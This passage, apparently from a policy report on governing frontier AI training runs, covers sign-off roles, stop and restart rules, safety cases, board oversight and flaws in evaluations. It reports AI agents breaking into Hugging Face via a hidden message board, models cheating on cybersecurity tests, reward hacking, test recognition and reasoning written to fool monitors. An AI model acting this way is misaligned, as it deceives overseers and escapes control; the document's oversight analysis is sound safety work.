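Full assessments take a lot of work. Anthropic gave up its three-month interval because teams spent their time repeating evaluations when they should have been making them more thorough. A sensible compromise is to run a quick automated test at every doubling and every two weeks, and the full assessment at the end of each stage or as soon as the quick test reaches the early-warning level. Testing more often will cause more false alarms, but it can't give a dangerous model extra chances to pass if a single crossing triggers the full assessment.

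Anthropic's current policy schedules risk reports by calendar time and sets no interval in compute. Anthropic also has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. This schedule informs the public, but a run owner needs a much shorter one.

### Fixed thresholds or an overall judgment of risk

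Fixed thresholds appeal most to people who have to rely on a company from outside. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. The critic had asked about an older, vaguer promise not to advance AI capabilities, and employees replied that the policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Outsiders can do that only if they can tell when the company has broken the commitment.

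Fixed levels can be useful even when they trigger no action. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had four levels, and version 2 kept only High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, accepts that Low and Medium had little practical effect but argues that they helped people compare models on a common scale. Without them, readers get less warning that a model is becoming dangerous.

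Anthropic argued for relying on judgment when it abandoned prespecified evaluations in 2024. Predefined tests may miss new risks or raise an alarm too early, and its best tests changed so often that having the board approve each one in advance was impractical. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's report, gives a later example of tests going out of date. It notes that the best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score so near the top that the results no longer distinguish them. A fixed pass mark on such a test would give the same result for every new model.

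*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should judge each change to a policy on its merits. If critics treat every revision as a betrayal, it argues, companies will be afraid to admit mistakes and will make smaller promises in the first place. Its author would have pushed for a far less ambitious original policy if that had been the expected standard.

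The record of overall judgments so far is not reassuring, however. Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that the August report concedes versions of his objections at several points but leaves its conclusions unchanged. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new capability levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

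The early-warning level should be a fixed number that, when reached, automatically holds the next stage of training until the approver has accepted a written safety case. Judgment is hard to avoid in deciding whether that case is convincing, but it is a poor way to decide whether a case is required, because the people judging also want the run to continue. The approver should remain free to refuse consent even when the score is low.

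### Measures with no agreed passing score

Developers have at least begun to set measurable goals for safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic committed to building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's protections. The method had to match or exceed the combined findings of the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, after a comparison with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic set the target in advance, but it measures how well the company finds jailbreaks and doesn't set a limit on how many are acceptable.

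A criterion for safeguards should also include a check that they are running on every route by which people can reach the model. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of one of its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and had not noticed it earlier.

Alignment has no comparable measure. In its August report, Anthropic bases its argument on a series of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its protections would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder forms. It raised its overall estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". The policy doesn't define these terms numerically or specify the level at which training would have to stop.

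Counting sabotage attempts in tests gives limited assurance, because attempts are rare and a single one could be serious. If a model makes no attempts in 10,000 independent trials, the usual 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, or one in 3,300. At a million tasks a day, that rate would allow 300 attempts daily. Lowering the limit to one attempt a day would take three million trials without an attempt. Even then, the result would hold only if the trials resembled real work and the model behaved the same way whether or not it recognised a test.

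Before a training run, the evaluator can write down which behaviours to look for, how many trials to conduct, and what rate of minor lapses is tolerable. A single confirmed attempt to deceive supervisors or disable monitoring should halt the run, whatever the model's average results. The approver then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and should record why.

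## Deciding who sets the criteria and who signs

The person who accepts the remaining risk of a run should not be the person who most wants it finished. A large laboratory can arrange this by dividing the work among departments, while a team of ten may have to find a second signatory outside the company. Both should name the people before the run starts, with a deputy for each so that the rules can still be applied when someone is absent.

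### Dividing the work

There are six jobs to fill: proposing the criteria, approving them, running the tests, declaring completion, stopping the run and agreeing to a restart. The run owner should help draft the criteria but, left alone, would tend to propose targets that the model will probably meet anyway. A specialist in the possible harm, such as a radiologist or a virologist, knows which errors matter, and the evaluator knows what a test can establish. In a large laboratory, the division might look like this:

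| Job | Who does it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Propose criteria | Run owner, evaluator and a specialist in the possible harm | Disagreements go to the approvers in writing |
| Approve criteria | Head of safety and an executive with no launch target; also a board committee for thresholds of severe harm | Signatures come before the first update |
| Run the tests | Evaluators who report outside the research department; an outside body for dangerous abilities | Only they hold the test questions |
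| Declare completion | Run owner names the checkpoint; head of safety and the executive sign | Either can refuse even if the model passed every test |
| Stop the run | Any engineer on duty, evaluator, security officer or approver | Nobody needs permission |
| Agree to a restart | Head of safety, head of security and the executive who approved the criteria | All three must agree |

Suppose a company of ten makes the eye-scan model. It has three engineers, a data manager, a part-time ophthalmologist, a founder who runs the business, and four people in sales and support.

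| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Propose criteria | Lead engineer and data manager |
| Approve criteria | Founder and ophthalmologist |
| Run the tests | Data manager, who alone holds the test scans |
| Declare completion | Founder and ophthalmologist, on the data manager's written results |
| Stop the run | Any of the ten |
| Agree to a restart | Founder and ophthalmologist, on the lead engineer's written account of the cause |

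The founder needs a product to sell and can end the ophthalmologist's contract, so the ophthalmologist's countersignature adds little. The company could instead ask a clinician at a partner hospital to countersign, for a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

A small team that trains general-purpose models can't afford specialists in every kind of catastrophe. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers below the frontier, starts with cheap preliminary evaluations and a threshold for general capability, then adds thresholds for specific hazards in a later set of measures. Such a team could sign off on most runs using the cheap tests and pay for outside experts only when a model crosses the general threshold.

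Published company rules are less strict about who may change the criteria. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows changes to be proposed by the Safety Advisory Group (an internal panel that assesses risks), several department heads, or executive leadership. The legal department runs the process. Material changes then go to a board committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than approval. Executives with launch dates to meet can therefore propose looser criteria, and the framework gives nobody outside management a clear right to refuse.

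Who the evaluators report to matters more than what their team is called. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. If so, the leaders of this work still report outside the research department, whichever department their staff belong to.

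### One person to stop, several to continue

It should take one person to stop a run and several to continue it, because a mistaken halt usually costs far less than a mistaken decision to go on. Suppose five people watch a 16-week run. In a week when a real danger is present, each has a 50% chance of recognising it. In an ordinary week, each has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm. If they judge independently, the outcome depends heavily on how many must agree:

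| Needed to stop the run | Chance of stopping it in a dangerous week | Expected false halts in 16 ordinary weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 97% | 1.5 |
| Any two | 81% | 0.06 |
| Any three | 50% | 0.001 |

Letting one person halt a run, rather than requiring two, raises the chance of catching a danger by 16 percentage points and adds about one and a half false halts per run. If a false halt wastes a day and one run in twenty develops a real danger, the one-person rule is worthwhile when missing a danger would be worse than losing about 190 days of training. If restarts are slow and a false halt wastes a week, that threshold rises to about 1,300 days. For a model that could break into other companies' systems, the rule looks worthwhile at either threshold. An eye-scan model can't hurt a patient while it is still in training, so the case for the rule there depends mainly on halts wasting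 little time.

Laboratories can limit the time and work lost to a halt without taking away the power to stop a run. The restart panel can commit to meeting within a day of any halt, and the software can save a checkpoint before the run stops. Someone could also misuse the power, so the log should record who stopped the run and why. But nobody should be penalized for a false alarm raised in good faith.

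Restarts, by contrast, call for unanimous approval. If each of three approvers would wrongly accept an unsafe restart 30% of the time, requiring all three to approve cuts the risk from 30% to 2.7%, if their errors are independent. In practice they will probably read the same report by the same engineers, so the true risk is between those two figures. Unanimity also blocks good restarts. If each approver wrongly refuses 10% of sound requests, again independently, the panel will turn down 27% of them on first submission.

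OpenAI's monitoring rules also put the burden of proof on those who want to continue. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an alert that goes to the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

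All this assumes that people who see a danger will act. If fear for their jobs cut each person's chance of stopping a dangerous run in a given week from 50% to 10%, the chance that at least one of the five would do so would fall from 97% to 41%. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, warned the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as openly as before. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. The letter gives one side of a dispute, but its request for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations would be reasonable whichever side was right.

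The people who can stop a run also need to know what others have seen. Before OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, an internal team noticed one of them using an improvised message board in late May. OpenAI later acknowledged that the leaders handling an incident in early July did not know about the board or grasp its significance. Giving the power to stop a run to the people who read the logs is safer than reserving it for managers who depend on their reports.

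### OpenAI's guidelines for frontier RL runs

OpenAI guidelines published on 28 September 2026 apply the same asymmetry before an RL run begins or continues, so one senior leader can block a run that others support. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues, ideally good enough to count as a safety case.

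According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, the case has to cover alignment training, containment and real-time monitoring. Alignment training includes a search for flawed tasks that let a model earn a high reward by cheating. Containment means the sealed environment in which the model runs.

Another team member then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. The wording doesn't specify whether the dissenter comes from outside the training team. An outsider would be the better choice, since a colleague on the same run has the same deadline.

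The case and the dissent go to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company considers this in performance reviews. Oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee get access to the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

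Many of these provisions were not yet firm rules. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a second Chinese report, says that each leader "should" have a veto and that the company had begun adopting the recommendations. In November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use or from staff use to release.

| Part of the system | Status |
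|---|---|
| Monitoring of RL runs that use tools, with a duty to pause | Required by August 2026 for models at least as capable as one called Sol |
| Written safety case | Recommended in September; introduced by November |
| Dissenting report, individual vetoes, performance reviews, committee access | OpenAI was putting these into practice in September |
| Framework that turns the guidelines into fixed rules | OpenAI was still writing it in September |
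| Rigour comparable to aviation or nuclear power | Long-term aim, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" |

The vetoes may be weaker than they look. A research vice-president can both lead a run and review it, and would then have little reason to veto it. The head of safety and the chief scientist are better placed to object, but both work for a chief executive who also wants the model. The arrangement would be stronger if at least one veto belonged to someone the chief executive can't dismiss.

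Holding leaders accountable for incidents in performance reviews can give them a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to classify them as minor. Reviews should therefore reward leaders for reporting problems early and penalise concealment more than the incident itself.

### What makes a safety case sound

Approval of a training run is only as good as the argument behind it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system in a particular setting. A model keeps changing during training, so a safety case for a training run must both describe the model and state how far training may continue before the evidence no longer applies.

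A team might argue that an RL run can continue for four more weeks without serious harm because the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, the environment would contain an attempt, and monitors would catch it in time. If each protection fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But a model that is good at hacking might use the same method to escape the environment and disable the monitors. If containment and monitoring fail together, the chance that all three protections fail rises to about one in a hundred.

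Other arguments fail if any one of their claims is false. The claim that the environment would hold might depend on five things, such as correct network settings and a complete list of connected services. If the five are independent and the team is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 77% sure of all of them. An approver should therefore ask, for each claim, whether the argument would still work if that claim were false.

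A safety case can follow the correct form and still fail. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed 14 people, found that the people who drew up its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The work became a paperwork exercise, and the independent adviser wrongly signed it off. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

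A dissenting report addresses that bias directly, but only if the dissenter has time, access to the raw logs and some standing in the company. OpenAI's guidelines require the training team to respond, and the approvers should also see any objection the team could not answer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies develop processes for both producing and reviewing safety cases, and that governments support an ecosystem of third parties. Outside reviewers would help most where everyone inside the company shares an assumption.

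A sound case also lists the facts that would invalidate it. OpenAI's governance framework calls for a record of the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. The September guidelines also require a plan for immediately pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case. Each key assumption can have its own halt trigger. For example, if the case relies on the model having no internet access, a single confirmed connection stops the run, and the approvers have to read a new case before training resumes.

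### How far a board committee's power reaches

Executives can veto a run, but they can also overrule or replace one another, so the next safeguard is the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group's report, describes the powers that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025. The committee oversees safety and security practices in "model development and deployment" and can require measures to reduce risk, up to halting a release. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.

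Training is part of development, so the committee's oversight plainly includes it. It is less certain that the committee can stop a run. The agreements also give it an approval right over company actions relating to safety and security, which could cover the start of a dangerous run. But OpenAI has not explained publicly how it interprets that phrase, and the committee's best-documented power is over releases. If the committee can only block releases, it can't protect anyone from a model that escapes during testing.

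According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its questions or requests for data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He said that the company had not pushed back. His testimony is evidence that the committee has influence, but it concerned releases rather than training runs, and the dates of the delays and the reasons for them are not public.

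The other two companies divide the authority differently. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares the arrangements as they stood that year:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who considers the risk | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership, with escalation of high-risk cases | Bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council |
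| Who sits above or alongside | Company leadership and the Safety and Security Committee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Google's Trust & Compliance Council |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. Outsiders therefore help choose who oversees the criteria, though they don't necessarily vote on any particular run.

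Google DeepMind's councils may have the most direct role during training, because they review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, which can happen before training ends. But all of the councils are internal to Google, so a decision to continue doesn't require approval from anyone outside the company.

Formal oversight has grown since the first frontier safety policies. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered only three companies and found that they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. OpenAI's committee now has powers that two state governments negotiated. These have a stronger basis than a company's own policy because OpenAI can't rewrite them on its own.

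### What NIST and ISO ask of management

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary standard, in 2023. Under the framework, executives should take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI, and organisations should document who does what. Regular assessments should involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. Management should then decide whether development or deployment should proceed, and make someone responsible for switching off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use.

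ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard that companies can seek certification under. Top management must set an AI policy, provide resources, assign responsibilities and authority, and review the whole management system at planned intervals. Designated managers approve the plan for treating risks and accept any remaining risk. The company must also conduct internal audits, with auditors chosen for impartiality. The standard's list of controls includes a process for reporting concerns.

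Carrying out these duties would show if nobody at a company knew who was responsible. But a company could meet them without adopting the two tables given earlier, because neither standard sets how many people must approve a training run, gives anyone a veto, or lets a single engineer stop a run. One executive could approve the criteria, accept the remaining risk and declare the run complete, as long as others did the auditing. OpenAI says in its governance framework that both standards inform its approach, which is a weaker claim than saying it is certified.

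### Independence, staffing and speed

Not For Private Gain objects mainly that the same people sit on the boards of both OpenAI's nonprofit and its company. By September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's. The restructuring agreements require a second such director within a year of the restructuring, which OpenAI completed in late October 2025. OpenAI had instead added two people to both boards, and each runs a business that is a significant OpenAI customer.

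One advantage of overlap is that directors who sit on both boards hear about problems sooner. They are also legally bound to put the mission first on safety questions, and the agreements require annual training on their duties to each board. But a director who has just approved a revenue target still has a conflict of interest, despite that legal duty. Adding one more independent director would help only a little, because the other members could still outvote the two independent directors.

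Staffing is probably the more serious constraint. All the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for its charitable grants. It is also unknown whether anyone told the committee about the containment failures that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but that is a different task from reading the safety case for every frontier RL run. A committee that meets occasionally can't review every run without staff to read logs and question engineers.

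Other critics doubt the company's culture leaves enough time for such checks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees warned that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule. The company answered that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. Piedmont Exedra reported that a former safety employee, a former director and an expert on nonprofit governance each suggested at the Musk trial that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission, though they appeared in a lawsuit against the company.

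David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made a broader criticism when he resigned in October 2026. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that no single human mistake leads to disaster.

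OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it would not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage. That week it cancelled the launch of an Astra model that had failed its safety tests. The cancellation is better evidence than a statement, because the company gave up something it wanted.

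The comparison with nuclear power is limited because engineers can study a reactor design for years before anyone builds it, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only by training it. OpenAI gives this as a reason why safety cases for AI can't yet match those in older industries. But the difficulty of predicting what a run will produce also strengthens the case for pausing between stages and having someone outside the team examine the results.

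Most of this criticism comes from former employees, campaigners or the company's opponents in court, and outsiders can check little of it. OpenAI could answer part of it by disclosing the dates of the committee's two formal delays, the reasons for them, how many staff the committee has, and whether it can stop a training run.

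## Checking that a passed test means what it seems to mean

An approver usually works from a short table of criteria, scores and passes, but a model can pass without having the ability or restraint that the criterion is meant to measure. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from a computer game, in which developers rewarded an RL agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. It would have passed any test that left the coin in its usual place. Moving the coin exposes the mistake, and evaluators can often run a similar check by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the score changes.

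### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Ordinary training measurements don't reveal it, according to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), because the loss falls and the test score rises just as they would if the model were improving.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect by leaking answers on purpose. Singh created 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no public clue to the right one, so a model that hadn't seen the answer could only guess. Singh then fine-tuned pairs of copies of two open models. One copy in each pair was trained on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest, so only one of them had seen the answer to any given task. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming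 language. The gain was almost as large when Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) and smaller when Singh changed their structure (2.8 to 5.6 points).

Gains of that size can determine whether a model meets a completion criterion. A model that would score 78% without leaked answers would score about 84% with the experiment's average gain of 6.3 points, and would pass a threshold of 82%. A larger test would reduce sampling error but not this bias. Accidental leaks may produce different gains, though, because each answer appeared 64 times in Singh's training data.

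Contamination can also make a model look as if it was trained on much more data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. A model fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks averaged 53.3%. With 1.2 million clean examples, 80 times as many as the first model had, the average was 61.2%, so contamination produced more than half the gain that came from the additional clean data.

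Leaks also affect the tests that leading developers rely on. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects, and OpenAI had used it to track progress under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter whose name was not in the task description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release history.

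OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. A judge model scored how much detail in their replies looked unpublished, and a second judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

Rewording old questions is a weak remedy, given Singh's results. Writing new ones after the team has collected its training data, and comparing scores on the two sets, works better. If a model gets 86% on 500 old questions and 79% on 500 new ones, the gap is almost three times its standard error. The new questions could be harder, so the evaluator should also test an older model whose training data predates both sets. If that model does equally well on both, leakage is the more likely explanation, and the approver should use the 79%.

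Safety tests also need prompts from sources that weren't used in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public report on the model's safety testing, describes a test of resistance to jailbreaks that used prompts from automated attackers. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. A model that had learned to resist only the attackers used in training would have done worse on that half.

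### Abilities that a weak test misses

A low score counts as a pass in a test of dangerous abilities, so weak elicitation favours the developer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much difference the computing allowance makes. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of expert work, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models' horizon on cybersecurity tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. In one test, a simulated attack on a company network, no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have accurately reported that every model failed.

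*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind that work, used deliberately simple methods. It gave six models five attempts at each task on five benchmarks, with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. The models could summarise their work when they ran out of context space, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. They were told whether each answer was correct in only one of the two conditions. Larger budgets helped a great deal in mathematics and cybersecurity but hardly at all on a set of medical questions, where every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

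The telltale sign is a score that is still rising when the budget runs out. Take the early-warning level of 39% from the invented weapons test described earlier, and suppose a model scores as follows:

| Tokens per task | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 23% |
| 3 million | 28% |
| 9 million | 33% |
| 27 million | 38% |

Every score is below 39%, but each tripling of the budget adds five points, so the next would probably put the model over the threshold. The evaluator should keep tripling the budget until the gain is small or the cost exceeds what a plausible attacker could pay. If neither happens, the result is a lower bound and the model has not passed.

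Elicitation involves more than computing power. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR showing that, on certain agent tasks, better tools and methods made much more difference than moving to a newer model. The feedback a model receives during a test should also suit the threat. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked, so telling the model whether it is right is realistic in a hacking test. Somebody trying to make a pathogen may wait weeks to find out, so the same practice would give the model faster feedback than a real attacker might get.

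*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' policies, checks whether they justify why the testers' efforts match those of potential attackers. It gave 75% on this point to a policy that tied the testers' effort to attackers' resources but did not state what resources it assumed attackers had. An approver needs that assumption stated, for example as "five skilled people, six months and $100,000".

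Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards, so evaluators can measure what it can do without refusals affecting the results. In a test of running influence campaigns, it scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. These objections are fair, but they would also have applied to a low score. Evaluators should therefore write down before the test what would make its result inconclusive.

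### Results from a different checkpoint

In 2026 AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint completed the simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete a second simulation. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

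The improvement from 3 to 6 could easily be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, the earlier one would get three or fewer about 18% of the time. The second simulation matters more, because one success proves that a model can do something. Anyone who had applied the first report to the newer checkpoint would have wrongly believed that it lacked an ability.

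Outside testers are especially likely to get an early version. In 2025 METR received an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before release. System cards have become more explicit about which version was tested. Anthropic says in its September 2026 card that results come from the final snapshots of the two configurations unless it specifies otherwise. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. When a reader compares scores from two cards, the same product name may therefore refer to different versions of the model.

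Small differences in score deserve little weight. OpenAI told Fortune (2026), after changing some of Astra's scores between two versions of its launch post, that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, the surrounding software and the evaluation run. If that is right, a criterion that a model passes by one point needs several evaluation runs on the final checkpoint.

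If the hash in the test report doesn't match the hash of the file put forward, the evaluator should repeat the tests. Outside testers who don't have time to repeat them all should start with the hardest tasks that the earlier checkpoint failed. A random sample would consist mostly of tasks that both versions handle equally well, and could miss an important new ability.

### Graders that reward the wrong thing

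People can seldom read every answer, so programs or other AI models do most of the grading. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer test set, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited that set too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and withdraws the recommendation.

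The audit began with software that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and found that 249 were broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they demanded details that the task never mentioned. Others accepted incomplete solutions, and this was the fault the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the whole set.

The headline score of 80.3% means that the model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. Only 482 tasks remain after removing those the engineers considered broken, so at least 105 of the passes must come from the removed tasks. Some of these passes may be good solutions that happened to satisfy a faulty test. Others may be incomplete or depend on remembered answers.

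A model can also reach a correct final answer by forbidden means. AISI's cybersecurity tasks require a model to find hidden text by exploiting a flaw, and software checks only whether the model found it. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in one study tried shortcuts or prohibited actions. A solved task may therefore be poor evidence of the skill the evaluator meant to measure, though it may reveal a different problem.

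Human reviewers can estimate an automated grader's errors by checking a random sample of its grades. Suppose the grader passes 340 of 400 answers, or 85%. A person checks 100 of the passes and finds 8 wrong, then checks 50 of the 60 failures and finds 5 that were right. The corrected total is 340 × 0.92 + 60 × 0.10, or about 319 correct answers, which is 79.7%. This estimate has an uncertainty of about 2 points, but if the threshold is 82%, the model has probably missed it, even though it seemed to pass comfortably.

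The reviewer should check failures as well as passes, whatever the score. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a set of health questions 19 days after publishing the card because it had misconfigured the test.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models doing real work, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real work. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of the three large developers scored highest in its family.

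These figures measure what models can do when asked directly, not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they then behave differently. The study also assumes that the models answered honestly, and its real conversations came from public collections that may not resemble any company's actual traffic. In one part of the study, models mistook real conversations for tests about half the time.

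Even so, a passing score is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it believes it is being tested and misbehaves in 1% of all other tasks. If it recognises 80% of tests, the evaluator will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2%. If it also mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, its rate in real use will be 0.9%, which is 4.5 times the measured rate. More generally, the real rate is the measured rate multiplied by (1 − f)/(1 − r), where r is the share of tests the model recognises and f is the share of real tasks it mistakes for tests.

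Test recognition also weakens results that show no lapses. As calculated earlier, 10,000 independent trials without a lapse put the upper limit on the true lapse rate at about one in 3,300. If the model took only 2,000 of those trials for real work, the limit for real work is about one in 670. The AUROC can't be used directly as r in these calculations, because it measures how well a model ranks pairs, not how many tests it recognises. The bias can also run the other way. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a test because it has worked out that its actions have no consequences.

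*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Models can also become more likely to recognise tests as training proceeds. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. A behaviour test that is sound for an early checkpoint may therefore be nearly useless for the final one.

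No available remedy is complete. Evaluators can build tests from real work, measure how easily the model can recognise each one as a test, and report that figure next to the score. They can also compare the results with what monitors find when a limited group of staff use the model for real work. OpenAI concedes in the Astra card that seeing no failures doesn't prove a model is reliable in other settings. An approver can reasonably accept a behaviour test as one piece of evidence for a restricted use, but shouldn't base a safety case on it alone.

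### Why the training process needs its own checks

Some faults leave no clear trace in the finished model. Current models usually write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and developers run monitors that check this text for signs of bad intentions. If the reward during RL depends on how the reasoning looks, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. It would then pass a test that relies on its reasoning, but the pass would be weak evidence that its intentions are good.

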